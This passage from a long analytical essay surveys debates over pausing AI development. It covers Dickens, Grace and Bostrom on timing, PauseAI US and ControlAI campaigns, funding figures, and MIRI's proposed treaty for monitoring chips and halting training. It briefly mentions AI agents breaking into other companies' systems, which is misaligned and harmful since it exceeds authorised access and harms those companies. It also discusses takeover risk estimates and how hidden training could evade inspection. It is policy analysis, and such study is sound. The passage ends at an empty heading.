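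He also expects illegal research to become easier to hide. AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up work on more capable AI, and probably by more, because improvements in capability are easier to measure. If one person with the latest model can do research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will find such research harder to catch. How much harder depends on the computing power the experiments require, since even an expert AI assistant is of limited use to somebody who can't obtain the chips. His argument is therefore strongest if algorithms keep becoming more efficient.

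Dickens's next reason concerns a plan in which the most careful developer stays ahead of its competitors until the last moment, then uses its lead to work on safety. Continuing might kill everyone, while stopping would certainly lose the company profits, and a competitor might kill everyone anyway. He doesn't believe executives could judge the risk rationally under that pressure. Finally, technology that replaces human labour may change society beyond recognition, and he thinks it is risky to rely on a plan that nobody will carry out until after that has happened.

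Dickens acknowledges that public opinion could be an important force in the other direction. The public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts taking people's jobs, so the political will to pause could outweigh the economic incentive to continue. He hopes it will, but doesn't think anyone should wait to find out. The same AI would make companies rich and put their workers out of a job, and nobody knows whether lobbyists or angry voters would win.

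Dickens writes in a footnote to the essay that by the time governments have the support and rules they need for a pause, pausing "as soon as possible" may already mean pausing "at human level". This makes the disagreement look smaller. People who want to stop AI now and those who want to stop it later would then have the same work to do this year, since both need governments that are able to stop it at all. They would still tell the public different things, and anyone who wants to speed up AI in the meantime would shorten the time left for that work.

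### Grace's case for starting now

Dickens presented his reasons as an addition to Katja Grace's short case for pausing as soon as possible. Grace, who is known for surveys of what AI researchers expect, replies to several arguments for waiting. One is that a late pause would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. She answers that nobody can stop AI development at a precisely chosen moment, and that it would become more dangerous while governments were still working out how to stop it.

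Others think support for pausing is limited and campaigners should save it for when it matters. Grace thinks an early pause would make a later one much more likely, because people doubt that a pause is possible and because doing anything once makes it easier to do again. She also expects the public to become more active once it sees that institutions can control technology.

Some readers doubted that practice helps. One pointed to the Covid pandemic, after which many people judged the restrictions harshly, and said a first attempt makes the next one easier only if people think it worked. Another thought the odds were about even that an early pause would make a later one more likely, because a pause that came before any obvious danger, or that let China catch up, could discredit the idea. Covid is an imperfect comparison, because lockdowns disrupted everyone's life and most people would barely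 notice a pause in training new models. But a pause that few people notice would teach the public less about what governments can do, which weakens Grace's hope that it would make the public more active.

Grace answers the claim that today's models aren't dangerous by saying that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that people can't tell how dangerous new ones are, and that waiting until everyone is sure would be far too late. Others respond to the same uncertainty by favouring a conditional pause, which would begin when tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. They want the pause agreed before anybody knows when it will be needed. They argue that more people can support a rule against building AI that tests find dangerous than an immediate stop, and that companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing. The plan's weakness is that it depends on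 the tests detecting the danger in time.

### Bostrom's case for waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published the most detailed argument for pausing late. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Let *x* be the risk that launching it immediately would kill everyone. Launching it would then increase people's life expectancy, compared with never doing so, if

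(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below about 97%. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and the comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

He then adds that option. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In his simplest model with waiting, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

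(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Until that moment, another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths, and afterward it saves less. The table gives results calculated from his formula.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at launch, if people wait | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
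| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short because people alive today are dying at a rate of one in 40 a year. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being wiped out by something other than AI. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait increases from eight months to 29 years. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question from the point of view of reducing existential risk, but left this for later work that "might never get done". Many people in the dispute about preparedness, including MacAskill, give great weight to future generations, so the short waits don't apply to their view.

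Bostrom uses a more elaborate model to argue for pausing late. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it does, they can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He therefore expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress. After a few more years, he expects further waiting to achieve little. In many of his scenarios the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly, sometimes faster than would happen by default, and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

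Bostrom doesn't claim that his argument settles what governments should do, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another. It may also drive AI research into military programmes, or become permanent. One critic replied that a pause in 2023 might have looked premature, but one in 2026 probably wouldn't. The critic added that most of Bostrom's other examples describe pauses that fail, which doesn't make racing ahead any safer. Another reader accepted Bostrom's focus on living people for the sake of argument and still thought that waiting about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably make sense, particularly if controlled systems near the level of top human experts could reduce deaths in the meantime.

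Dickens and Bostrom disagree most directly about who will be able to choose a pause. Bostrom thinks the date at which AGI arrives is hard to change, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition, while a pause afterwards may depend more on the deliberate choices of company leaders or policymakers. Dickens expects those same leaders to be under the greatest pressure to continue at that point. In Bostrom's models, the decision-maker can pause whenever it is best to, so the models can't show who is right. If a month of pause after AGI is worth three times as much as a month now, but governments are only a quarter as likely to achieve it, campaigners should ask for the early pause. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little room for a company to pause alone. He also notes that if American and Chinese projects were level, they might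 have to agree to suspend large training runs together.

He also mentions a benefit of campaigning that Dickens doesn't. Even if calls for a pause fail, they might bring more funding to AI safety, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, or prompt the world to prepare more seriously for AGI.

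## PauseAI US and ControlAI on where people and effort go

Bostrom suggested that a failed campaign for a pause might at least bring more money to AI safety. Some pause campaigners think AI safety already takes people and money that should go towards stopping AI. Dai warned that experts with careers at stake might one day resist a pause, but these campaigners say the damage has already happened. They mainly criticize jobs at AI companies, technical research and cautious policy papers. They discuss AGI preparedness much less often, so it's unclear how far their evidence applies to it.

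### Elmore's break with effective altruism

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US after about ten years in effective altruism, where she had organised at Harvard and worked for the research group Rethink Priorities. She says that she had to quit her job and lost a community she loved because she campaigned for a pause. In a farewell post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she called herself hypocritical for telling people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from the inside while she was still trying to change effective altruism from the inside. She would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, although they could still ask her for help leaving.

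Around the end of 2025 she explained why PauseAI US had not entered the forum's donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a pot of money between charities. The main reason was family circumstances, but she had also stopped believing that effective altruists were worth trying to persuade. She wrote that they now either work at AI companies or wish they did. In her view, they trained for technical safety research and get the most status from it, and they would lose their good relations with the industry if they supported a pause. She thinks they demand rigorous arguments for a pause so that they can avoid considering one.

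She is just as hard on people who join a company while openly worried about it. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. In a long explanation, he said that technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore called him a sellout. The pause campaigns probably didn't lose a worker, since he came from grantmaking and research and could have stayed there. If his move hurt them, it hurt their credibility, because a legislator who hears that AI might end humanity will wonder why people who believe this go to work for the companies building it.

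Elmore's most persuasive example concerns protests. She says effective altruists wouldn't come to hers, then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. Suppose 300 people would each join a march if they expected at least 200 others. If the last march drew 40, they all stay home, and the next one draws 40 again. They predicted the turnout correctly, even though all 300 would have joined a larger march. Elmore can't show how many people are in that position, but a small crowd is weak evidence that a campaign lacks support.

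Several people who answered Elmore were on her side. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and thought it unwise to write off people like them. Another pointed out that PauseAI US had ranked very well in the previous donation election, narrowly missing a payout, and that forum users usually upvoted her posts. Elmore replied that younger and less involved users like the idea of a pause. Her quarrel was with the core community around San Francisco that works on AI, which is a much narrower claim than the one in her posts.

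Another commenter thought the two sides differed mainly over a few estimates, such as how well a pause movement would work and how much useful safety research people can do inside companies. Elmore said this overlooked an assumption, common among effective altruists, that her campaign fails unless it wins a full international pause. She argued that shifting public opinion also makes weaker safety measures easier to pass, so the strategy works at any scale. Her argument reverses the complement reply, since here the campaign for a pause helps people who want weaker measures.

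The two camps can also work together. At a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026, the organisers arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty people. A MIRI employee who attended in a private capacity found the group's strategy more reasonable than the online arguments had suggested. The employee's favourite meeting was one in which a PauseAI organiser presented the policy and the employee explained the technical danger. PauseAI US won't work with AI companies, but says it cautiously supports some technical safety work. One reader of the employee's account thought even that caution was terribly mistaken, because they expect AGI to arrive whatever the campaigners do and think people will then need all the alignment research they can get. So supporters of alignment research can also accuse a pause campaign of diverting effort.

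### What effective altruists say they want

One person who replied to Elmore's farewell cited a survey in which only 5% of forum users wanted to speed up AI. The survey, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, was an informal forum poll that asked people to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere with no regulation to never building AGI. Only 39 people voted, so 5% is about two people.

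| Position | Share | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Speed up AI in a safer US company | 5% | 2 |

Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who want AGI never to exist could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. This sample wasn't random, because people chose whether to vote, and the poll's author warned that it might be heavily biased. Some voters may also have averaged several views to pick one point on the scale.

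A companion poll with 27 voters asked which personal choices were acceptable. Between 67% and 74% thought it was all right to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those would accept a job making AI more capable. This result is closer to Elmore's complaint. Most of these voters had no objection to working for the companies that would have to pause, even though most voters in the other poll wanted some kind of pause, now or later.

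*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, let about 30 voters agree or disagree with each position separately. A global pause starting now got the most support, a pause by one country got almost none, and never building AGI met strong opposition. So people who want a pause often want AGI eventually, and they would need some preparedness work for when the pause ends.

The few dozen forum users who answered the polls don't control the movement's money. A commenter on the forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* claimed that the vast majority of money, power and influence in effective altruism backs racing to superintelligence "safely". The polls' author cited the results in reply, but conceded that they didn't necessarily represent the movement's money, power or influence.

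A survey of leaders at a private summit on existential risk in February 2026 gives a better idea of influential opinion. The organisers later published 59 sets of answers. Of these respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, one of MacAskill's main causes. Asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, respondents put advocacy in the top group, while only 15% chose technical safety research. So they wanted more preparedness and more advocacy, though advocacy covers much more than campaigns for a pause. One respondent wanted a separate category for a pause or slowdown and would have given it "much more". A critic objected that most attendees shared the organisers' outlook and had received memos promoting work on human takeover. The organisers accepted the first point but thought the memos had mattered less than the critic implied.

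### Alfour's "Spectre"

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, made the broadest version of the complaint in February 2026. He thinks most lawmakers have never heard that AI might wipe out humanity. ControlAI gets their attention with cold emails, briefs them in person, and asks them to take a public position. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest step because people already want to survive.

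Before the campaign began, Alfour says, many policy experts warned against raising extinction with politicians because the subject was too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable. Some recommended talking about current problems instead. Alfour calls whatever keeps producing such alternatives "the Spectre". An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic, and an engineer can join a company's safety department or an organisation that tests models. A policy expert can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. People can defend each choice, but in every case they avoid telling the public and politicians plainly about the danger. He blames people's fear of seeming extreme, a community that rewards clever plans, and the self-interest of those with ties to AI companies,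 but doesn't allege a conspiracy.

Alfour has some direct evidence about money. He says people often asked him, while he was raising funds for ControlAI, why they shouldn't support a less problematic project instead. His experience mirrors MacAskill's story about the donor who gave nothing because "AI safety" seemed to mean a ban. Neither man says how much money went elsewhere, and a funder who asks Alfour that question may still decide to give.

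The Spectre is harder to test. Alfour asks readers inclined to discount his results to consider why those objections came to mind first, much as Elmore treats demands for rigour as avoidance. Both may be right about some people. But if every objection is treated as a symptom, none can be evidence against the theory, and honest disagreement about what works would produce the same pattern of careers. After several short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, ControlAI raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence and extinction. Alfour says the results of its first, traditional methods were unclear, and that things improved noticeably when it moved to its present plan of informing lawmakers directly. That suggests the plan suited ControlAI better, but it doesn't show that people who chose other work were avoiding the subject. Habryka told Alfour that the deepfakes campaign had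 been misleading, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied misleading anyone.

### Whether signatures amount to influence

ControlAI began emailing British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. A year later it had passed 100 supporters, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Alfour counted 112 in his February essay, after more than 150 briefings, and by 5 May 2026 there were 125. The campaign gained about eight supporters a month in the first year and about five a month afterwards. The supporters signed a statement in which they declare that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but not for a ban.

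The campaign has also spread abroad. In March, ControlAI (2026) reported that its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators have since backed a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

One commenter was unimpressed that only 35 of the 112 supporters were members of the House of Commons, about one MP in 20. The commenter looked up five of the 35 at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. For the others, the commenter found either nothing about AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a separate motion on AI, which suggested that such signatures are easy to get. The commenter also thought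 little of the two debates ControlAI had prompted in the House of Lords, because the Lords discusses several subjects every working day.

Alfour replied that his essay wasn't an impact report. He said experts had predicted that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and had been wrong. He also thinks honesty is worthwhile in itself, so people in AI policy who believe in the risk of extinction should say so clearly whether or not it works. The signatures are evidence against the experts' prediction, but they don't show that briefing politicians achieves more than testing models or improving regulation step by step. Alfour needs that comparison to call the alternatives a waste. Lake's speech counts against him here, because much of it was about experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour lists that kind of work among the Spectre's projects,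 yet it gave Lake, who supports his campaign, material for the speech.

Another reader asked how many signatures ControlAI gets for its effort. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* responds to such questions by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, a conflict of interest they declare. They found that ControlAI had recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of the others, with about three people working on it. But its total of 125 includes members of the Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The comparison comes out differently if you count only MPs, who decide whether a government survives.

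| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth, for a climate change law | 412 | about 42 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

The other three campaigned on subjects that MPs already knew well, whereas almost no legislator anywhere had taken a position on AI and extinction when ControlAI started, so matching Zero Hour is a good result. lgonza also calls ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but that doesn't follow from the speed of recruitment. ControlAI also has little access to ministers. Over roughly the same period, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 AI-related meetings with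 British ministers, and ControlAI had about one.

Another commenter thought briefings might win gestures, such as signing a vague statement, but doubted that they alone would produce laws that stop somebody from making a lot of money. Alfour said his goal was a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Some of his supporters have since taken harder steps. In February Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, argued for a moratorium under his own name in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others tabled an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency.

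Sobel then introduced a bill in September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it, but also connects it to the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so ControlAI can't claim all the credit. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the ban, and that the government replied that it wasn't the right approach. The bill's second reading is due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expects it to go little further without government support. The supporters have done what Alfour hoped, but the government has refused the first measure that would have restricted any company.

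The ban also leaves room for preparedness. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks that merely slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat. But he stresses in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI's draft US bill would let other AI development continue. AI that stops short of superintelligence could put millions of people out of work or help a general stage a coup, so a country that passed the bill would still need plans for both.

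### Whether political will is the bottleneck

In the summer of 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argued that AI safety now lacks political will more than it lacks research. The director begins the essay by warning readers to discount its argument, because CeSIA does the kind of work the essay recommends. The director argues that companies and governments don't carry out the safety measures researchers have already worked out. For instance, screening orders for synthetic DNA is cheap and widely supported, but the United States still doesn't require it.

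The essay takes its estimate of what political will could achieve from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, and at 7% under a strong international agreement to slow down. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%. These are one researcher's guesses, but with the revised figure, a campaign that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would reduce the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

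The director also gives a first-hand account of self-censorship. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk, to avoid putting officials off, and CeSIA hesitated for two weeks before refusing to sign. CeSIA had also removed the page about risks from its website, which the director now regrets. This account is better evidence for Alfour's pattern than his own list of careers, because it shows people who feared catastrophe choosing not to mention the danger.

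Some of the essay's figures are less solid. It says that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. If a handful means five, the number has doubled roughly once a year. The essay also says that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned existential risk. A reader found that about 7% mentioned losing control of AI in some form, and the director added the correction.

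Alfour thinks persuasion comes naturally once politicians have the facts. The director disagrees, citing a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, which are about the most effective method known, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The director concludes that a single meeting with a minister's adviser will change almost nothing. Both could be right if signing a statement takes much less conviction than spending political capital on it. That would explain why ControlAI wins over about half the politicians it briefs while so few make AI a priority.

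The essay doesn't argue for stopping research, which it calls the right response to open questions such as whether AI systems are conscious. It concedes that badly chosen regulation could do harm, and that purely campaigning organisations may lose their seat at international meetings. The director wants somebody to fund research that would prove the essay wrong. The essay's criticism of preparedness is about method. The director says people in the movement now write about governing space without having engaged with the United Nations, which has worked on the subject for about fifty years.

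### What budgets and headcounts can show

Pause campaigns are small. Around the end of 2025, PauseAI US had three staff and an annual budget of about $440,000, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. ControlAI had between nine and 15 staff. By comparison, Kairos, which runs AI safety training projects and helps start new organisations, announced in 2026 that it had received $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That is $25 million a year, about 57 times the annual budget of PauseAI US.

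The CeSIA director cites a 2025 estimate that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The estimate comes from the head of an advocacy group that had trouble getting funding, so he had an interest in the result. The director would like one advocate for each researcher, or even three. If total staff stayed the same, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to reach the first ratio and about 138 to reach the second.

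None of these figures covers preparedness alone. Kairos trains people for AI safety generally, and the staff estimate covers all AI governance research. Preparedness still has few staff, so if the campaigns have lost people and money to other work, they much more likely lost them to technical safety and conventional policy research than to the study of coups or space law.

A large gap also doesn't show that either side took people from the other. If 150 academics who had never considered campaigning join a field of 50 researchers and 50 campaigners to do research, the field ends up with 200 researchers and 50 campaigners. A field that starts with 150 researchers and 100 campaigners ends up with the same numbers if half its campaigners switch to research, but only this second field lost any campaigners.

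Elmore says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause and was really serving Anthropic's interests, but she gave no evidence of that motive. When another user mentioned PauseAI US's fundraising challenges, she answered that it has many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and isn't particularly short of money for its age. The user pointed out that a funder may reject an organisation because it strongly opposes the organisation or because the application fell just short. Funders could settle more of this dispute by publishing which pause campaigns they turned down and what they supported instead.

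Changes over time are more useful than totals. Between March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse published their agenda, and the spring of 2026, ControlAI gained most of its British supporters and expanded its work in Canada and Germany. Preparedness work clearly didn't stop ControlAI from growing, though ControlAI might have grown faster without it.

Volunteers are the people the campaigns are least likely to have lost to preparedness work. One of Elmore's readers remembered that in 2019 effective altruism had many enthusiastic members with spare time and struggled to find work for them. PauseAI's local organisers have since found things such people could do, like talking to strangers in the queue at a music festival, which would not take away anyone a research institute needed.

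## Preparing to be able to stop: MIRI's off switch and the Pacing the Frontier letter

Protests and briefings try to persuade governments to stop AI development. A government that agreed would still need to know where the world's AI chips are, what their owners use them for, and how to respond to a country that refuses to stop. MIRI wants governments to build that capacity, which it calls an off switch, before they decide whether to use it. This is also preparation for advanced AI, but it doesn't assume AGI will be built, and campaigners for a halt have little reason to call it a diversion.

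### Four ways the world might respond to AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions that would help people choose between them.

In "Light-Touch", private companies build AI and governments interfere little, much as they do today. Barnett and Scher don't believe this can last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armies and economies. Until then, they expect someone to release very capable models openly, which could help terrorists make biological weapons. They doubt that investing heavily in defences, as some people propose, would work, since a pathogen seems much easier to turn into a weapon than to defend against.

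In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. It would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, align its models, keep them away from terrorists, and turn its lead into decisive power. Somebody would also have to stop the project's leaders from seizing that power.

In the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, AI development slows without an agreement because each country expects its rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This requires security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to monitor projects and interfere with them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so projects are currently hard to hide, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

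MIRI favours "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the ability to stop AI development and later use it. One of the risks MIRI rates is "bad lock-in", which means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
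| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgments, and the first column reflects the view that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy would change that column, but would still have to address the high ratings for misuse and war. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they acknowledge that it would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy".

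They think people who disagree about whether to halt AI development should still agree that humanity ought to be able to. Passengers who argue about whether a train is going too fast can all want it to have brakes. The comparison works for people who are unsure about a halt, but less well for people who want their own country to win the race. They see an international system that can stop American companies as a danger in itself.

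### How the switch would work

Barnett and Scher later drafted a treaty with other MIRI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

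Under the draft, the coalition would first set limits on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations the chips carry out. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and supervision between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so nobody could legally train a model on even that scale again. People could keep using existing models.

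Governments would then have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would check sales records, electricity use and whistleblower reports, and inspect suspicious buildings. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. New chips are easier to track from the factory, since few companies make them.

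The draft would require owners to keep any collection of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a monitored building. The H100 is a leading data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is twice the one Yudkowsky and Soares suggested in their book. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a hidden group of 16 would need about two years to reach the upper limit on training, but only a week to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore do a lot to prevent training runs above the upper limit, which are banned, but little to prevent unapproved runs between the two limits.

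Inspectors would also have to check what the monitored chips are doing, especially whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. At first this would require constant physical access, but the coalition would try to replace the inspectors with devices built into the chips that owners couldn't tamper with. MIRI has since pointed to research showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator reports enough detail. An inspector could then repeat part of a declared calculation to check whether the operator had told the truth.

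The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Without it, better algorithms would soon undo the draft's two limits on training runs, an upper limit and one a hundred times lower, below which a run needs no permission. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they have recently, a run small enough to need no permission could match one at today's upper limit in a little over four years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those. Progress can also come suddenly, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of progress by itself.

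They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would probably mean that someone had done banned research. Work on narrow uses of AI would stay legal.

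If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues don't list those means, but they compare them to past interventions, some involving force, against countries that violated arms-control agreements.

MIRI's researchers think their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. They admit that the political will doesn't exist and that new methods of building AI could defeat the treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures that build trust between countries. Those first stages are also useful to governments that never want a halt, so this kind of preparation can attract people whom a campaign for a ban would put off.

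The switch gets harder to build with time, as chips spread and governments build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Their claim that the treaty would be sufficient may already be out of date, since Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress since the summer of 2026. Anyone who hopes to pause at human level therefore has a reason to start building the switch now, even if they don't want to use it for years.

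### Whether the halt has an ending

Some critics want governments to control AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* refers readers to the group's international proposal, AI 2040: Plan A. Under a plan of this kind, developers would keep building more capable systems as long as they could be confident of controlling them, and would use those systems for safety research.

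Supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan. They say it would slow the ordinary safety research that might show when a halt could end, because researchers couldn't study more capable systems. One of them says that similar agreements have often broken down in war games. After ten years, a new government might withdraw, or a country might discover a rival's secret project, and development would resume whether or not anybody was ready.

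The draft does include conditions for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers should first have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and should agree on which methods work. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. A defender of the treaty added that it creates an international body that can change the rules, and that the people running that body in twenty years will know far more than anyone writing an exit plan today. MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, so once that body approved new development, the world would be roughly where supporters of Plan A want to start.

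This answers the charge that MIRI wants a permanent ban, but it doesn't explain how researchers would meet the conditions. They would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while studying only much weaker systems. Supporters of Plan A face a similar problem, because a method that works on the strongest system they can control may fail on the next one. Their point about collapse is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty may not last as long as it needs to, and that leaders may have to choose between building superintelligence themselves and risking that a secret project does it first. If a halt can end early, what people do during it matters more. If it collapsed in its tenth year, the world would be much better off having spent those years working on alignment, job losses and the control of governments than having done nothing.

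### Who would control the chips

The other criticism is that a halt would itself concentrate power. Whoever controlled the world's computing supply could use that control for other purposes, and one critic thinks this would make a permanent dictatorship more likely, led by a head of state instead of the head of an AI company.

A supporter of a halt replied that no single authority would control the chips. Each country would enforce the restrictions within its own borders, as countries do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a leader who built dangerous AI would risk sanctions or war. The critic rejected the comparison because a state can control uranium without controlling what people do with the electricity it produces, whereas people use AI chips for almost everything. Even if every country kept its promises, the critic argued, each government would have gained new tools for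 controlling its own citizens.

The treaty protects states from each other much better than it protects people from their own state. Suppose a president takes office in the sixth year of a halt and appoints a friend to run the national chip inspectorate. By then hospitals, banks, newspapers and the opposition party all depend on AI that runs in buildings the inspectorate can enter and shut down. If the president secretly lets the army train a new model, foreign inspectors may catch him. But if he cuts off the opposition party's AI during an election, he breaks no promise to any other country.

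Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central AI facilities, monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the default path carries "far greater authoritarianism risk", because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest safeguards such as shared control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

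The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with MIRI's earlier ratings, which gave a halt and the Light-Touch world the same middling risk of bad lock-in. Scher and colleagues may have become more worried about the companies, or they may expect the present situation to turn into a national project, for which Barnett and Scher rated that risk as high. In the earlier ratings, bad lock-in was the only one of the four risks that a halt wouldn't reduce to low.

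MIRI's plan therefore depends on part of the preparedness agenda. Somebody has to design inspections that show whether a chip is training a banned model without revealing anything else about its owner. Courts or rival parties need a way to stop officials from using chip controls against political opponents. Only the US and China would sit on the treaty's governing council at first, so other countries would give up a technology without a vote on when to resume, and would want a promise about sharing its benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss similar problems under coups and power-sharing. Scher and colleagues say leaders may want progress on concentrated power, unemployment and misuse before they lift the halt, but protection against abuse of the chip controls would have to exist when the halt began.

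This argument answers the diversion objection for only part of the agenda. A campaigner could accept it and still think nobody should be spending this year writing about the ownership of distant galaxies.

### The employees' letter

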